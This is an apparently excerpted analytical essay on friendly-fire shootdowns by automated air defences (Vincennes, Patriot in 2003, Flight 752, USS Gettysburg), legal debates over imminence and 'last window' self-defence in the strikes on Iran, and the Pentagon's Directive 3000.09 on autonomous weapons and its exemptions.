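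Investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. CNAS suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented the shooting. Such software could have shown in large figures that the aircraft was climbing. But if a doctrine statement had copied the crew's orders, the system would have fired automatically at any "assumed enemy" that kept closing after a warning, and would probably have destroyed the airliner sooner. The captain had said he would engage at 20 miles but then chose to wait. This gave him another minute or so, but he did not learn in that time that the aircraft was an airliner.

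The recording also showed that the first public account was wrong. The Pentagon had announced that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The inquiry contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. The radar had worked, and the errors came from the operators, the displays and the order to assume hostility. Investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the IFF equipment follow the selected track, and training crews among simulated airliners. The head of Central Command said he would have the order about Iranian tracks corrected, but the rules of engagement did not change.

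### Patriot, 2003: two errors in eleven

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. As it began to descend, the Patriot system classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

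The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found fault at every level.

- Setting: the criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so they were very broad. Investigators thought they should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- Sensor: the Tornado did not answer the encrypted IFF challenge, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
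- Operators: their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the airspace.
- Rule: the rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. U.S. Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British finding, since the British investigators counted those rules among the causes. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, drew the lesson that automatic systems "will work within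 the parameters given to them".

After the first accident, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a launch, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready. He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher brought to ready could fire immediately, and the first available one did. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and hit a nearby American F/A-18.

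Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Counting the two friendly aircraft, Patriot engaged 11 targets, 18% of them friendly. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this rate unacceptable.

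The board also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those weeks, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Few people would call that error rate high, but with only nine real missiles in the sky, two errors made nearly a fifth of the shots wrong. For the same reason, a single warning of a nuclear attack is weak evidence that one is under way.

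The board blamed weak links between air-defence units, an operating method that was "largely automatic", and poor IFF, which exercises had already exposed. It wanted operators to have more control. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had also become worse at tracking aircraft because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

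After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This ended the false alarms, but Hawley writes that it also took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile can hit before the crew gets permission to fire. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Army later changed the command procedures and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, though in 2017 Hawley still thought their training was too short.

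### Flight 752, 2020: a radar facing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its forces were expecting retaliation, but Iran had not closed its airspace.

Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the unit, which used short-range Tor missiles, had not properly realigned its equipment after moving to a new position. Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre. His orders were to hold fire unless he had permission, but he fired anyway, and fired again about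 half a minute later.

On this account, a setting was wrong, communications failed and the operator broke the rule, but the radar had detected a real aircraft. Nothing in the account suggests that the system fired automatically. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, assembled its own forensic team, which found no evidence of a planned attack. The team held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for keeping the airspace open and for poor control of their missile units, and criticised the Iranian report for leaving much unexplained. An Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces in 2023. Canada also began an international effort to get governments and airlines to close or avoid airspace near fighting, which protects passengers however many mistakes a missile crew makes.

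### Errors since 2024

Drones have made identification harder, because air defences now have to watch for many small, slow aircraft among their own. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, on guard in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at a drone after its crew asked allies whether it was theirs and none claimed it. Both missiles failed. The German defence ministry confirmed that the drone was not hostile, and press reports identified it as an American Reaper. The crew had followed a sensible procedure, but allied forces could not identify the drone as theirs in time.

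On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier over the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the first aircraft ejected and survived. A Navy investigation released in December 2025 found that the crew had mistaken the fighters for anti-ship missiles, that the ship's identification equipment and data links had had problems, and that the captain's decision was wrong given everything known on board. The ship had also trained too little with the rest of its group. Much of this was also true of the Vincennes 36 years earlier, although the people in that aircraft were killed.

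Three days after the Gettysburg's error, an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people, after being damaged near Grozny in southern Russia. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles fired at Ukrainian drones had exploded a few metres from it. By his account, the crews had identified their targets correctly, but the airliner was too close to the drones. If so, closing the airspace earlier would have saved the aircraft, but a better threat score would not.

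In March 2026, during Iranian attacks on Gulf states, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to U.S. Central Command. All six crew members survived.

### The case for automatic fire

Automatic fire is the only workable defence against some attacks. If a crew has the 40 seconds of judging time worked out above and needs 10 seconds for each track, it can deal with four missiles that arrive together, but a fifth will get through however skilled the crew is. An attacker who knows this will send more than four. CNAS says Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes because of such raids. Even Hawley, who had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode since 1992, accepts that people cannot control the details of a ballistic missile engagement.

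Interceptions have also saved many lives, although they are investigated less than mistakes. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to destroy a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which said it and its allies had stopped 99% of them. The public record does not show how many of these shots were automatic, but few navies would send a ship into the Red Sea without a weapon that can fire by itself.

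Defenders of these systems point out that a person can still intervene. CNAS writes that Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby. Hawley doubts that the person will notice in time. In his experience, people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. He says that the American requirement for "positive human control" has often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. Some scholars argue that decades of such practice have lowered the standard of human control that governments accept in general. The Patriot accidents support Hawley's view, but the evidence from ships is less clear because crews who were in full control made the worst naval errors.

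One compromise is to allow automatic fire only against missiles and require a human decision for anything that might carry people. Aegis doctrine statements already make this possible. The compromise is sound as long as the computer can tell missiles from aircraft, and it works best for targets that resemble nothing else, such as a fast missile just above the waves. But in 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so this rule would have permitted both shots.

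## From 2001: wider readings of imminence and plans to strike before launch

An air-defence crew acts against something already in the air. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, several governments claimed a right to act much earlier, against enemies who had launched nothing and might not have chosen a date for an attack. They first made this claim in legal statements, and some defence ministries later built weapons programmes around similar reasoning.

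### The strategy of 2002

In its September 2002 National Security Strategy, the George W. Bush administration claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack" (quoted in O'Meara). It argued that terrorists do not mass troops on a border, and that one attack with nuclear or biological weapons could do more harm than a country should have to suffer before it responds. Most lawyers call this preventive force, although the administration called it preemption.

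Few other governments adopted the doctrine. O'Meara finds almost no state practice supporting it except Israel's. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, rejected it. Britain also rejected it, in a parliamentary statement of April 2004, while its troops were in Iraq alongside the Americans.

Senaratne and Mahingoda's *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold* treats the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a case of "imminence inflation", in which officials presented a speculative threat as an urgent one. The Bush administration did present the threat this way in public, but its formal letter to the Security Council relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions about Iraqi disarmament, and Britain relied on those alone. The invasion is therefore weak evidence that states accepted a right of preventive self-defence. It is more useful for studying false alarms, because inspectors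 later found none of the weapons stockpiles that the two governments had confidently described.

### A threat that never stops being imminent

The next change widened the meaning of "imminent". Under Barack Obama, the United States used drones to kill suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Government lawyers reasoned that a leader who plots constantly is a "continuing" imminent threat, even between plots. Attorney General Eric Holder said in a 2012 speech, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), that the president need not wait for "some theoretical end-stage of planning". Under a Justice Department paper that became public in 2013, a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future.

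Obama's May 2013 rules for strikes outside war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would die. They did not require comparable certainty about the attack that the strike was supposed to prevent.

In August 2015 a British drone strike in Syria killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff. Britain told the Security Council that he had been planning and directing "imminent armed attacks" on the UK. A parliamentary committee agreed that a state may act against an imminent attack, but the government has published little of the evidence that Khan was about to carry one out.

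### Bethlehem's five factors

Daniel Bethlehem, who had been the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles in 2012 to narrow the gap between academic law and what officials were already doing. He thought a government should judge whether an attack is imminent from all the circumstances. JUSTICE (2025), a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, reproduces his five factors, which are in summary:

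1. the nature and immediacy of the threat;
2. the probability of an attack;
3. whether the expected attack belongs to a pattern of continuing armed activity;
4. the likely scale of the attack, and the harm it would do if nobody acted;
5. whether there will be other chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

Bethlehem added that a state may find an attack imminent without knowing where it will happen or what form it will take, provided it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for its conclusion.

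Time is now only part of the first factor. The second and fourth together resemble the arithmetic of the two errors. But Bethlehem gave the factors no weights or minimum values, so a government can make up for weak evidence by describing a terrible attack. Judges apply similar unweighted lists in other areas of law, but they hear both sides first, and few governments ever have to defend a claim of self-defence in court.

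Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, adopted the factors in April 2016. Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, adopted them in January 2017 but still rejected force against threats that are not imminent. George Brandis, the Australian attorney general, adopted them in April 2017 and added that a victim may act when it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself against someone clearly committed to attacking it.

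Bethlehem's article is about armed groups. The case for reading imminence flexibly is strongest for them, because a terrorist cell can hide its preparations and has no diplomatic channels. Other lawyers have since applied his list to Iran, whose government negotiates and has admitted nuclear inspectors, though it has often obstructed them.

An American drone strike in Baghdad on 3 January 2020 killed a state official, the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The Trump administration at first stressed that he had been about to attack Americans. Its letter to the Security Council five days later described an escalating series of armed attacks that Iran and its militias had already carried out. Past attacks were easier to prove than future ones, but international law forbids reprisals, meaning force that only answers a past attack, so the United States still needed to show that more attacks were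 coming.

### Will there be another chance?

The idea in Brandis's speech comes from Michael Schmitt, an American legal scholar who proposed it in 2003 and restated it in the Lieber Institute article. His last-window test depends on whether the victim will have another opportunity to stop the attack, rather than on how soon the attack will come. The attacker must have the intent and capability to attack, and this must be the last chance for an effective defence. If any of these conditions is missing, the force is preventive and unlawful.

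The last-window test makes sense in some cases. Suppose police know that a bomber has built his device and is in a certain house tonight, but they don't know when he will use it. If he leaves, nobody will find him again. Police might have to let him go under the Caroline formula because the bombing could be a month away, but the last-window test allows them to act now because waiting would gain them nothing.

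A closing window raises the chance that waiting will make the defence fail, but it does not make an attack more likely. Schmitt addressed this in 2003 by requiring that the attack be "almost certainly going to occur" and that the attacker be irrevocably committed.

That condition can determine whether a strike is permitted. Suppose officials put the chance of a nuclear attack at 5% and consider a missed attack 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The 2003 version of the test rules out a strike, because 5% is far from certain. If the size of the threat may lower the certainty required, weighing the two errors gives a threshold of 1%, and the strike is permitted. Nearly any hostile country with a nuclear programme might meet that standard.

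### Israel's case in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders. Four days later Israel's UN ambassador sent the Security Council a letter from the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, justifying the operation (Danon, 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*). Sa'ar called the threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes "existential and imminent" and wrote that this had been the "last window of opportunity" to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. He also described an armed conflict already under way.

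Israel had a good deal to support this. Iran had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at it in April and October 2024 and, according to Sa'ar, planned to build 10,000 more within three years. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the attack. Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had called Israel a cancerous tumour that would be eradicated. Iran could also assemble a weapon quickly and in secret, then store it too deep underground for Israel to destroy. According to Just Security, Israeli intelligence had reportedly learned that Iran was making final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon, but Israel described this in its letter only as a "critical development".

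The evidence against an imminent nuclear attack was also strong. Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had said in March that Iran was not building one, although she also said its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without such weapons. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June.

Schmitt concluded that Israel's strikes on Iran failed the traditional test of imminence, and that under his own test lawyers could reasonably argue either way. To make the argument for Israel, he accepted that capability might include the likelihood of acquiring a weapon soon, because a finished one would be so hard to reach. He also thought that a state that repeatedly threatens to destroy another should bear the risk that its threats are taken literally. Nicholas Tsagourias found the strikes lawful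 in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*.

Israel later put less weight on imminence. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2026), a legal paper published in JUSTICE (2026), starts from the position that Israel and Iran were already at war, so Israel did not need to justify resorting to force, and uses imminence as a fallback argument. The ministry denied that the operation was preventive, saying that Israel had acted against a government that had already turned its threats into attacks, not merely against the acquisition of a weapon.

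### Heller's objection

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replied to Schmitt and Tsagourias within days, in Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025). Customary law changes when states generally accept a new rule, and he counted at most four that had claimed this one: the United States, Britain, Australia and now Israel. He contrasted them with the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive" and that nobody should reinterpret it.

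The count is less one-sided than it looks, because the 2019 declaration condemned preemptive attack in general and did not mention a last window. Members also depart from the movement's declarations when it suits them. India, a founding member, called its February 2019 air strike inside Pakistan preemptive and cited an imminent danger. But India's claim fits the older test of imminence, so Heller is right that very few governments support the last-window test.

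Heller's second objection is that the test has no firm limits. In 2022 Schmitt wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine failed the test, and he listed the capability to attack as essential. Three years later, he was willing to count a capability that Iran did not yet have. Heller asks how near "near-term" is, how likely the opponent must be to get the weapon, and whether a state whose bombs can't destroy deep bunkers may strike earlier than one whose bombs can. He thinks governments using the test will at best misjudge an opponent's intentions, and will more likely use it as a pretext.

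Heller concedes that a strict reading of Article 51 is hard to defend in an age of hypersonic missiles, and he would accept force against an attack that is about to happen. O'Meara's position is between Heller's and Schmitt's. He doubts that judging imminence by context is yet customary law, but thinks it could work if force remained the only reasonable way to stop a "positively identified" attack. Even a grave threat would not be enough if it were only latent.

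### The American case, 2025 and 2026

American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. Dorothy Shea, the acting head of the American mission, reported the strikes as collective self-defence of Israel in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). She wrote that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a nuclear device unused, but she did not use the word "imminent". The American claim depended on Israel's own claim to self-defence, because a state can use force in collective self-defence only if the state it is helping has a right to defend itself.

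Iran replied, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), that there was no evidence of a weapons programme and that American intelligence had acknowledged this. It argued that claims of an imminent threat therefore had no legal basis.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called the operation "the latest stage" of a continuing armed conflict and said that any judgement of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian conduct. In its letter of the same day, Israel again argued that its window for action was closing, because without immediate action Iran's capabilities would soon have passed the point at which Israel could defend itself, according to *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis,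 2026).

Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest American explanation on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" because it was already at war with Iran, and had been since at least June 2025. He described that month's ceasefire as a pause for negotiations, during which all sides planned for more fighting. He also argued that a state should not lose its right of self-defence by trying to make peace and failing, since that would give it a reason not to try. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law had made a similar argument for Israel, that a country at war does not have to wait until the next attack is imminent.

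This argument removes the threshold altogether. It works like declaring a force hostile, but applies to a whole country. Rubinstein did discuss the last window in a footnote, where he wrote that the last effective chance to prevent a nuclear attack by Iran or a similar state would, in practice, come before that state obtained the weapon. Under Schmitt's original test, force at that stage would be preventive, because the attacker still lacks the capability.

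Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, replied three days later in *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, published in Just Security. He argued that Rubinstein had confused two bodies of law. The Geneva Conventions apply once an armed conflict begins, and the capture of a single soldier can be enough to begin one. But that capture cannot give a state a lasting right to attack. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, and nobody thinks this made the 2022 invasion lawful.

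Finucane also disputed the facts. Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country between the June 2025 war and February 2026, and Trump had announced the "Official END" of that war. Iran's 2024 barrages had followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or Iranian soil. The Omani mediators said the February 2026 negotiations were due to continue the following week. Egan's 2016 speech, which Rubinstein cited, dealt with armed groups after a *lawful* first use of force, so it could not show that the first use was lawful.

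On 2 May Trump notified Congress that the hostilities that began in February had "terminated", as Just Security reported. This made the administration's own theory harder to defend. American law limits hostilities without congressional approval to 60 days, so the government had reason to tell Congress that the war was over, even though it also had reason to tell the UN that the war had never stopped.

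On balance, the critics have the stronger legal argument. Schmitt had called the June 2025 strikes a hard case. Shortly before the February 2026 strikes, he co-wrote an analysis that found no basis for them in self-defence, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). The last-window test also has to apply to both sides. By late February, Iran faced two enemies that had bombed it during negotiations eight months earlier, and American forces had been gathering in the region for weeks. If Iran had fired first at their bases, its lawyers could have cited at least as much evidence of intent, capability and a closing window as Israel's could.

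### What other governments did

At the Security Council's emergency meeting on 28 February 2026, Russia, China and Pakistan criticised the attack on Iran, and Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of the law, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East*. Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, and they avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Canada and Australia supported the aim of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran but did not endorse a theory of self-defence.

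Iran had meanwhile fired at American bases in Gulf states, and on 11 March the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* condemned those attacks as a breach of international law. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli campaign, as Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) pointed out. When the Council condemned the Osirak raid in 1981, the United States voted in favour, but in 2026 it could veto any criticism of itself. The Council's silence shows that a state with a veto, or with a close ally that has one, can claim a wider right to strike first and act on it with little legal consequence. It does not show that governments have accepted such a right.

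### Programmes for striking before launch

South Korea and Japan have made plans to strike missiles that are still on the ground, and the United States adopted a similar aim in January 2025.

| Programme | What must happen before a strike | Who decides | What is public about automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: Kill Chain | Clear signs that North Korea is about to use nuclear weapons or missiles | The president, as commander-in-chief; any delegation is secret | The defence ministry plans to use AI to find and track launchers, but has announced no plan for software to order a strike |
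| Japan: counterstrike capability | An armed attack has begun, though it need not have done any damage | The prime minister and cabinet, with parliament's approval, which can come afterwards in an emergency | The government has ruled out lethal weapons that work without human involvement |
| United States: missile-defence order | The order names no sign | The order names nobody; the president commands the forces | The order does not mention AI |

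Kill Chain is one part of a South Korean plan that also includes missile defences and retaliation against North Korea's leaders. When the military presented it in the early 2010s, it allowed one minute to detect a missile being readied, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to hit it. Those 30 minutes suited missiles that crews had to fuel in the open. North Korea has since built many solid-fuel missiles, which can leave a tunnel and fire within minutes. South Korea can respond by striking faster or by acting on earlier but weaker evidence, such as a launcher leaving its shelter. As a presidential candidate in January 2022, Yoon Suk-yeol argued that a hypersonic missile could reach the Seoul area in under a minute and that only a preemptive strike could stop it.

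Japan's strategy of December 2022 rules out preemptive strikes. A counterstrike is lawful only after an attack has begun, if no other means can stop it, and with the minimum force necessary. But Japanese governments have long held that an attack begins when the enemy starts to carry it out, which can be before any missile lands. In 2003 the defence minister, Shigeru Ishiba, gave the example of North Korea announcing that it would turn Tokyo into a sea of fire and then starting to fuel its missiles. This view is close to Dinstein's interceptive self-defence. On paper it is stricter than the standard in South Korea's Kill Chain, but officers in both countries might have to judge the same launcher on the same evidence. Ishiba's example is also out of date, because solid-fuel missiles don't need to be fuelled before launch.

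In the order of 27 January 2025 that began the project now called Golden Dome, Trump asked the Pentagon for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch and in the boost phase". Hitting a missile in the boost phase, the few minutes when its motors burn, is interception, but hitting it before launch is preemptive force unless a war has already begun. The order puts both in a single item on a list of defensive capabilities. Some pre-launch attacks may be electronic or cyber attacks that destroy nothing. Officials might authorise those on weaker evidence because a mistake seems less serious, though the country whose missile stops responding may disagree. In May 2025, Russia and China objected that the project encourages weapons for destroying missiles before launch.

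### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, described the danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

A simple model shows when this fear is dangerous. Suppose a country loses 60 units in a war if it strikes first, 100 if the enemy does, and nothing if there is peace. If it strikes, it loses 60. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability that the enemy will attack, so striking is better only when that probability is above 60%. The threshold is high because a first strike makes war certain. If new weapons could destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, the loss from striking first might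 fall to 20, and the threshold to 20%. The enemy's threshold would fall too, because being struck first would be worse for it than before. Schelling therefore favoured protecting each side's weapons, so that neither would gain much by going first.

Launcher movements are weaker evidence of a planned attack when a country might also move its launchers to protect them. Suppose South Korean officials put the chance of a northern attack at 10% and then see launchers leaving their shelters. If North Korea would move them 90% of the time when planning an attack and 20% of the time otherwise, the sighting raises the probability of an attack to 33%. But North Korea knows that Kill Chain targets those shelters, so in a crisis it might move the launchers 80% of the time even with no plan to attack. The sighting would then raise the probability only to 11%, and a force that struck on that sign would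 be wrong eight times in nine.

Officials who understood this would treat the precautionary movement as almost no evidence of a coming attack. But the last-window test would still give them a reason to strike, because a launcher that has left its shelter may be impossible to find an hour later. North Korea faces the same problem. Its 2022 law allows it to use nuclear weapons when it judges certain attacks to be imminent, and South Korean aircraft dispersing for safety may look like the start of one.

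### How often states preempt

The historical record is more reassuring than the model. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that striking first does political harm that leaders take seriously. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack but decided against a preemptive air strike, partly for fear of losing American support.

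Laboratory evidence suggests that fear of attack can lead people to strike first. In 2013 Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi published an experiment in which a player could pay to make a partner lose money and the ability to retaliate. Players attacked more often when the partner could also attack than when the partner could not. This supports Schelling's account of the motive. It does not undermine Reiter's account of why governments resist that motive, because the players had only small sums at stake and no allies to offend.

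Reiter's count leaves out preventive wars, which would include the strikes on Iran, because neither Israel nor the United States published evidence that Iran was about to attack. Iran's own conduct is more relevant to his theory. In February 2026 it had strong reason to fear a surprise attack and could see the forces gathering, but it did not fire first. Because Iran was much weaker than its opponents and had no nuclear weapons, its restraint is only a limited guide to what North Korea would do if its leaders believed that a strike on their missiles was minutes away.

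## From 2012: autonomy policy and its exemption for defence

In November 2012, the year Daniel Bethlehem published his factors for judging imminence, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a policy on how far its forces could automate the firing of weapons. The directive, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, governs how the armed forces design, test and approve autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It contains no test of imminence and leaves when to fire to the law and the rules of engagement. It has never banned autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that news reports often claim it does.

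### "Appropriate" judgment

The directive's main requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can vary by weapon, by kind of warfare and even by function within a single weapon. Human judgment does not have to mean controlling the weapon by hand. A captain who knows what the Phalanx close-in gun will fire at, and who switches it to automatic on entering the Red Sea, has judged when, where and why to use it, even if nobody on board looks at the missile it destroys.

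The flexibility suits missile defences that have to fire automatically, but it also makes the requirement hard to violate. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. An official who thought a captain had delegated too much would therefore have little to cite.

Some supporting requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. A console built to that standard might have prevented the second Patriot accident of 2003, when an order to bring launchers to ready status caused one to fire.

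### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons have to pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target, that its tests include realistic enemy interference, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon may need a new review if its algorithms, targets or planned operating locations change substantially.

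The reviewers can therefore examine what a weapon treats as a target, but the directive sets no standard for how much evidence of an attack the weapon should need.

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to Breaking Defense, and the department later would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons it had reviewed. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers, which the deputy defence secretary can grant in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to give notice of every waiver and, through 2029, to report each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

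### Four exempt uses

Four kinds of use do not need the senior review. The conditions below come from the 2023 U.S. Department of Defense directive. The last column is an interpretation, because the directive does not mention stages of an attack.

| Exempt use | Conditions | Stage at which the machine may act by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Defending bases with people on them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft | An operator supervises; the targets are materiel; the defence is local; the purpose is to intercept an attempted attack that is time-critical or would saturate the defence | A weapon in flight, and arguably an attacker approaching |
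| Defending uncrewed craft | An operator supervises; the targets are materiel; the craft is on operations | None stated, so at least an attacker approaching |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming | The targets are materiel; the use follows the policy on non-lethal weapons | None stated |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | An operator selects each target or specific group of targets; the weapon has no autonomous mode | None, because the operator decides |

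Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot belong in the first row. The words "intercept" and "attempted" imply that an attack has begun. This could limit the machine to weapons in flight, or it could also include an aircraft closing in to bomb a ship, in which case the machine would be acting on weaker evidence. The conditions also concern the weapon's intended use, which doesn't guarantee what it will hit. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was supervising a weapon meant for last-minute defence against missiles. The engagement would have fitted the exemption in every respect except that the target was an aircraft misclassified as a missile.

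"Materiel" means equipment, which in ordinary Pentagon usage includes aircraft and ships with people aboard. The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive instead ruled out "selecting humans as targets". Neither wording exempts a machine that aims at a soldier on foot, but both appear to exempt one that fires at an aircraft with a pilot inside.

The 2012 exemption covered only crewed platforms and installations, and a weapon defending a platform had to be on board it. The Department of Defense kept these limits when it amended the policy in 2017. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from what it defends, and to the defence of uncrewed craft. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that including uncrewed craft made it easier to develop armed robots.

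The exemption for uncrewed craft is the looser of the two because it does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. This is odd, since waiting puts no one aboard at risk. Suppose that losing a drone boat does 1 unit of harm and mistakenly shooting down a crewed aircraft does 9. Under the formula for weighing the two errors, firing is then justified only if the probability that the aircraft is attacking exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The drafters may have assumed that these weapons would mostly shoot at other drones, which would make a mistake much less harmful, but the text does not limit them to drones.

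The service developing a weapon initially decides whether it is exempt, and a working group of officials advises if asked. Developers should document the decision before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders may not later use or modify an exempt weapon for other purposes without senior approval. This requirement guards against threshold drift, but it depends on someone noticing that a weapon is no longer being used for local defence, and the directive sets no distance for "local".

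### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Some members of Congress may know more, because the defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it.

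The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster. It requires the military's AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That resembles the existing idea of operator supervision.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego warned Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, in a letter that a rapid rewrite of the policy could put American troops and their allies at risk. He wrote that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident, in the hope that the host country would restrict American access to its bases or airspace (DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)). Automatic defences are particularly vulnerable to such manipulation, because anyone who learns which signals trigger them may be able to fake those signals. Michael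 Horowitz, the former official who led the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

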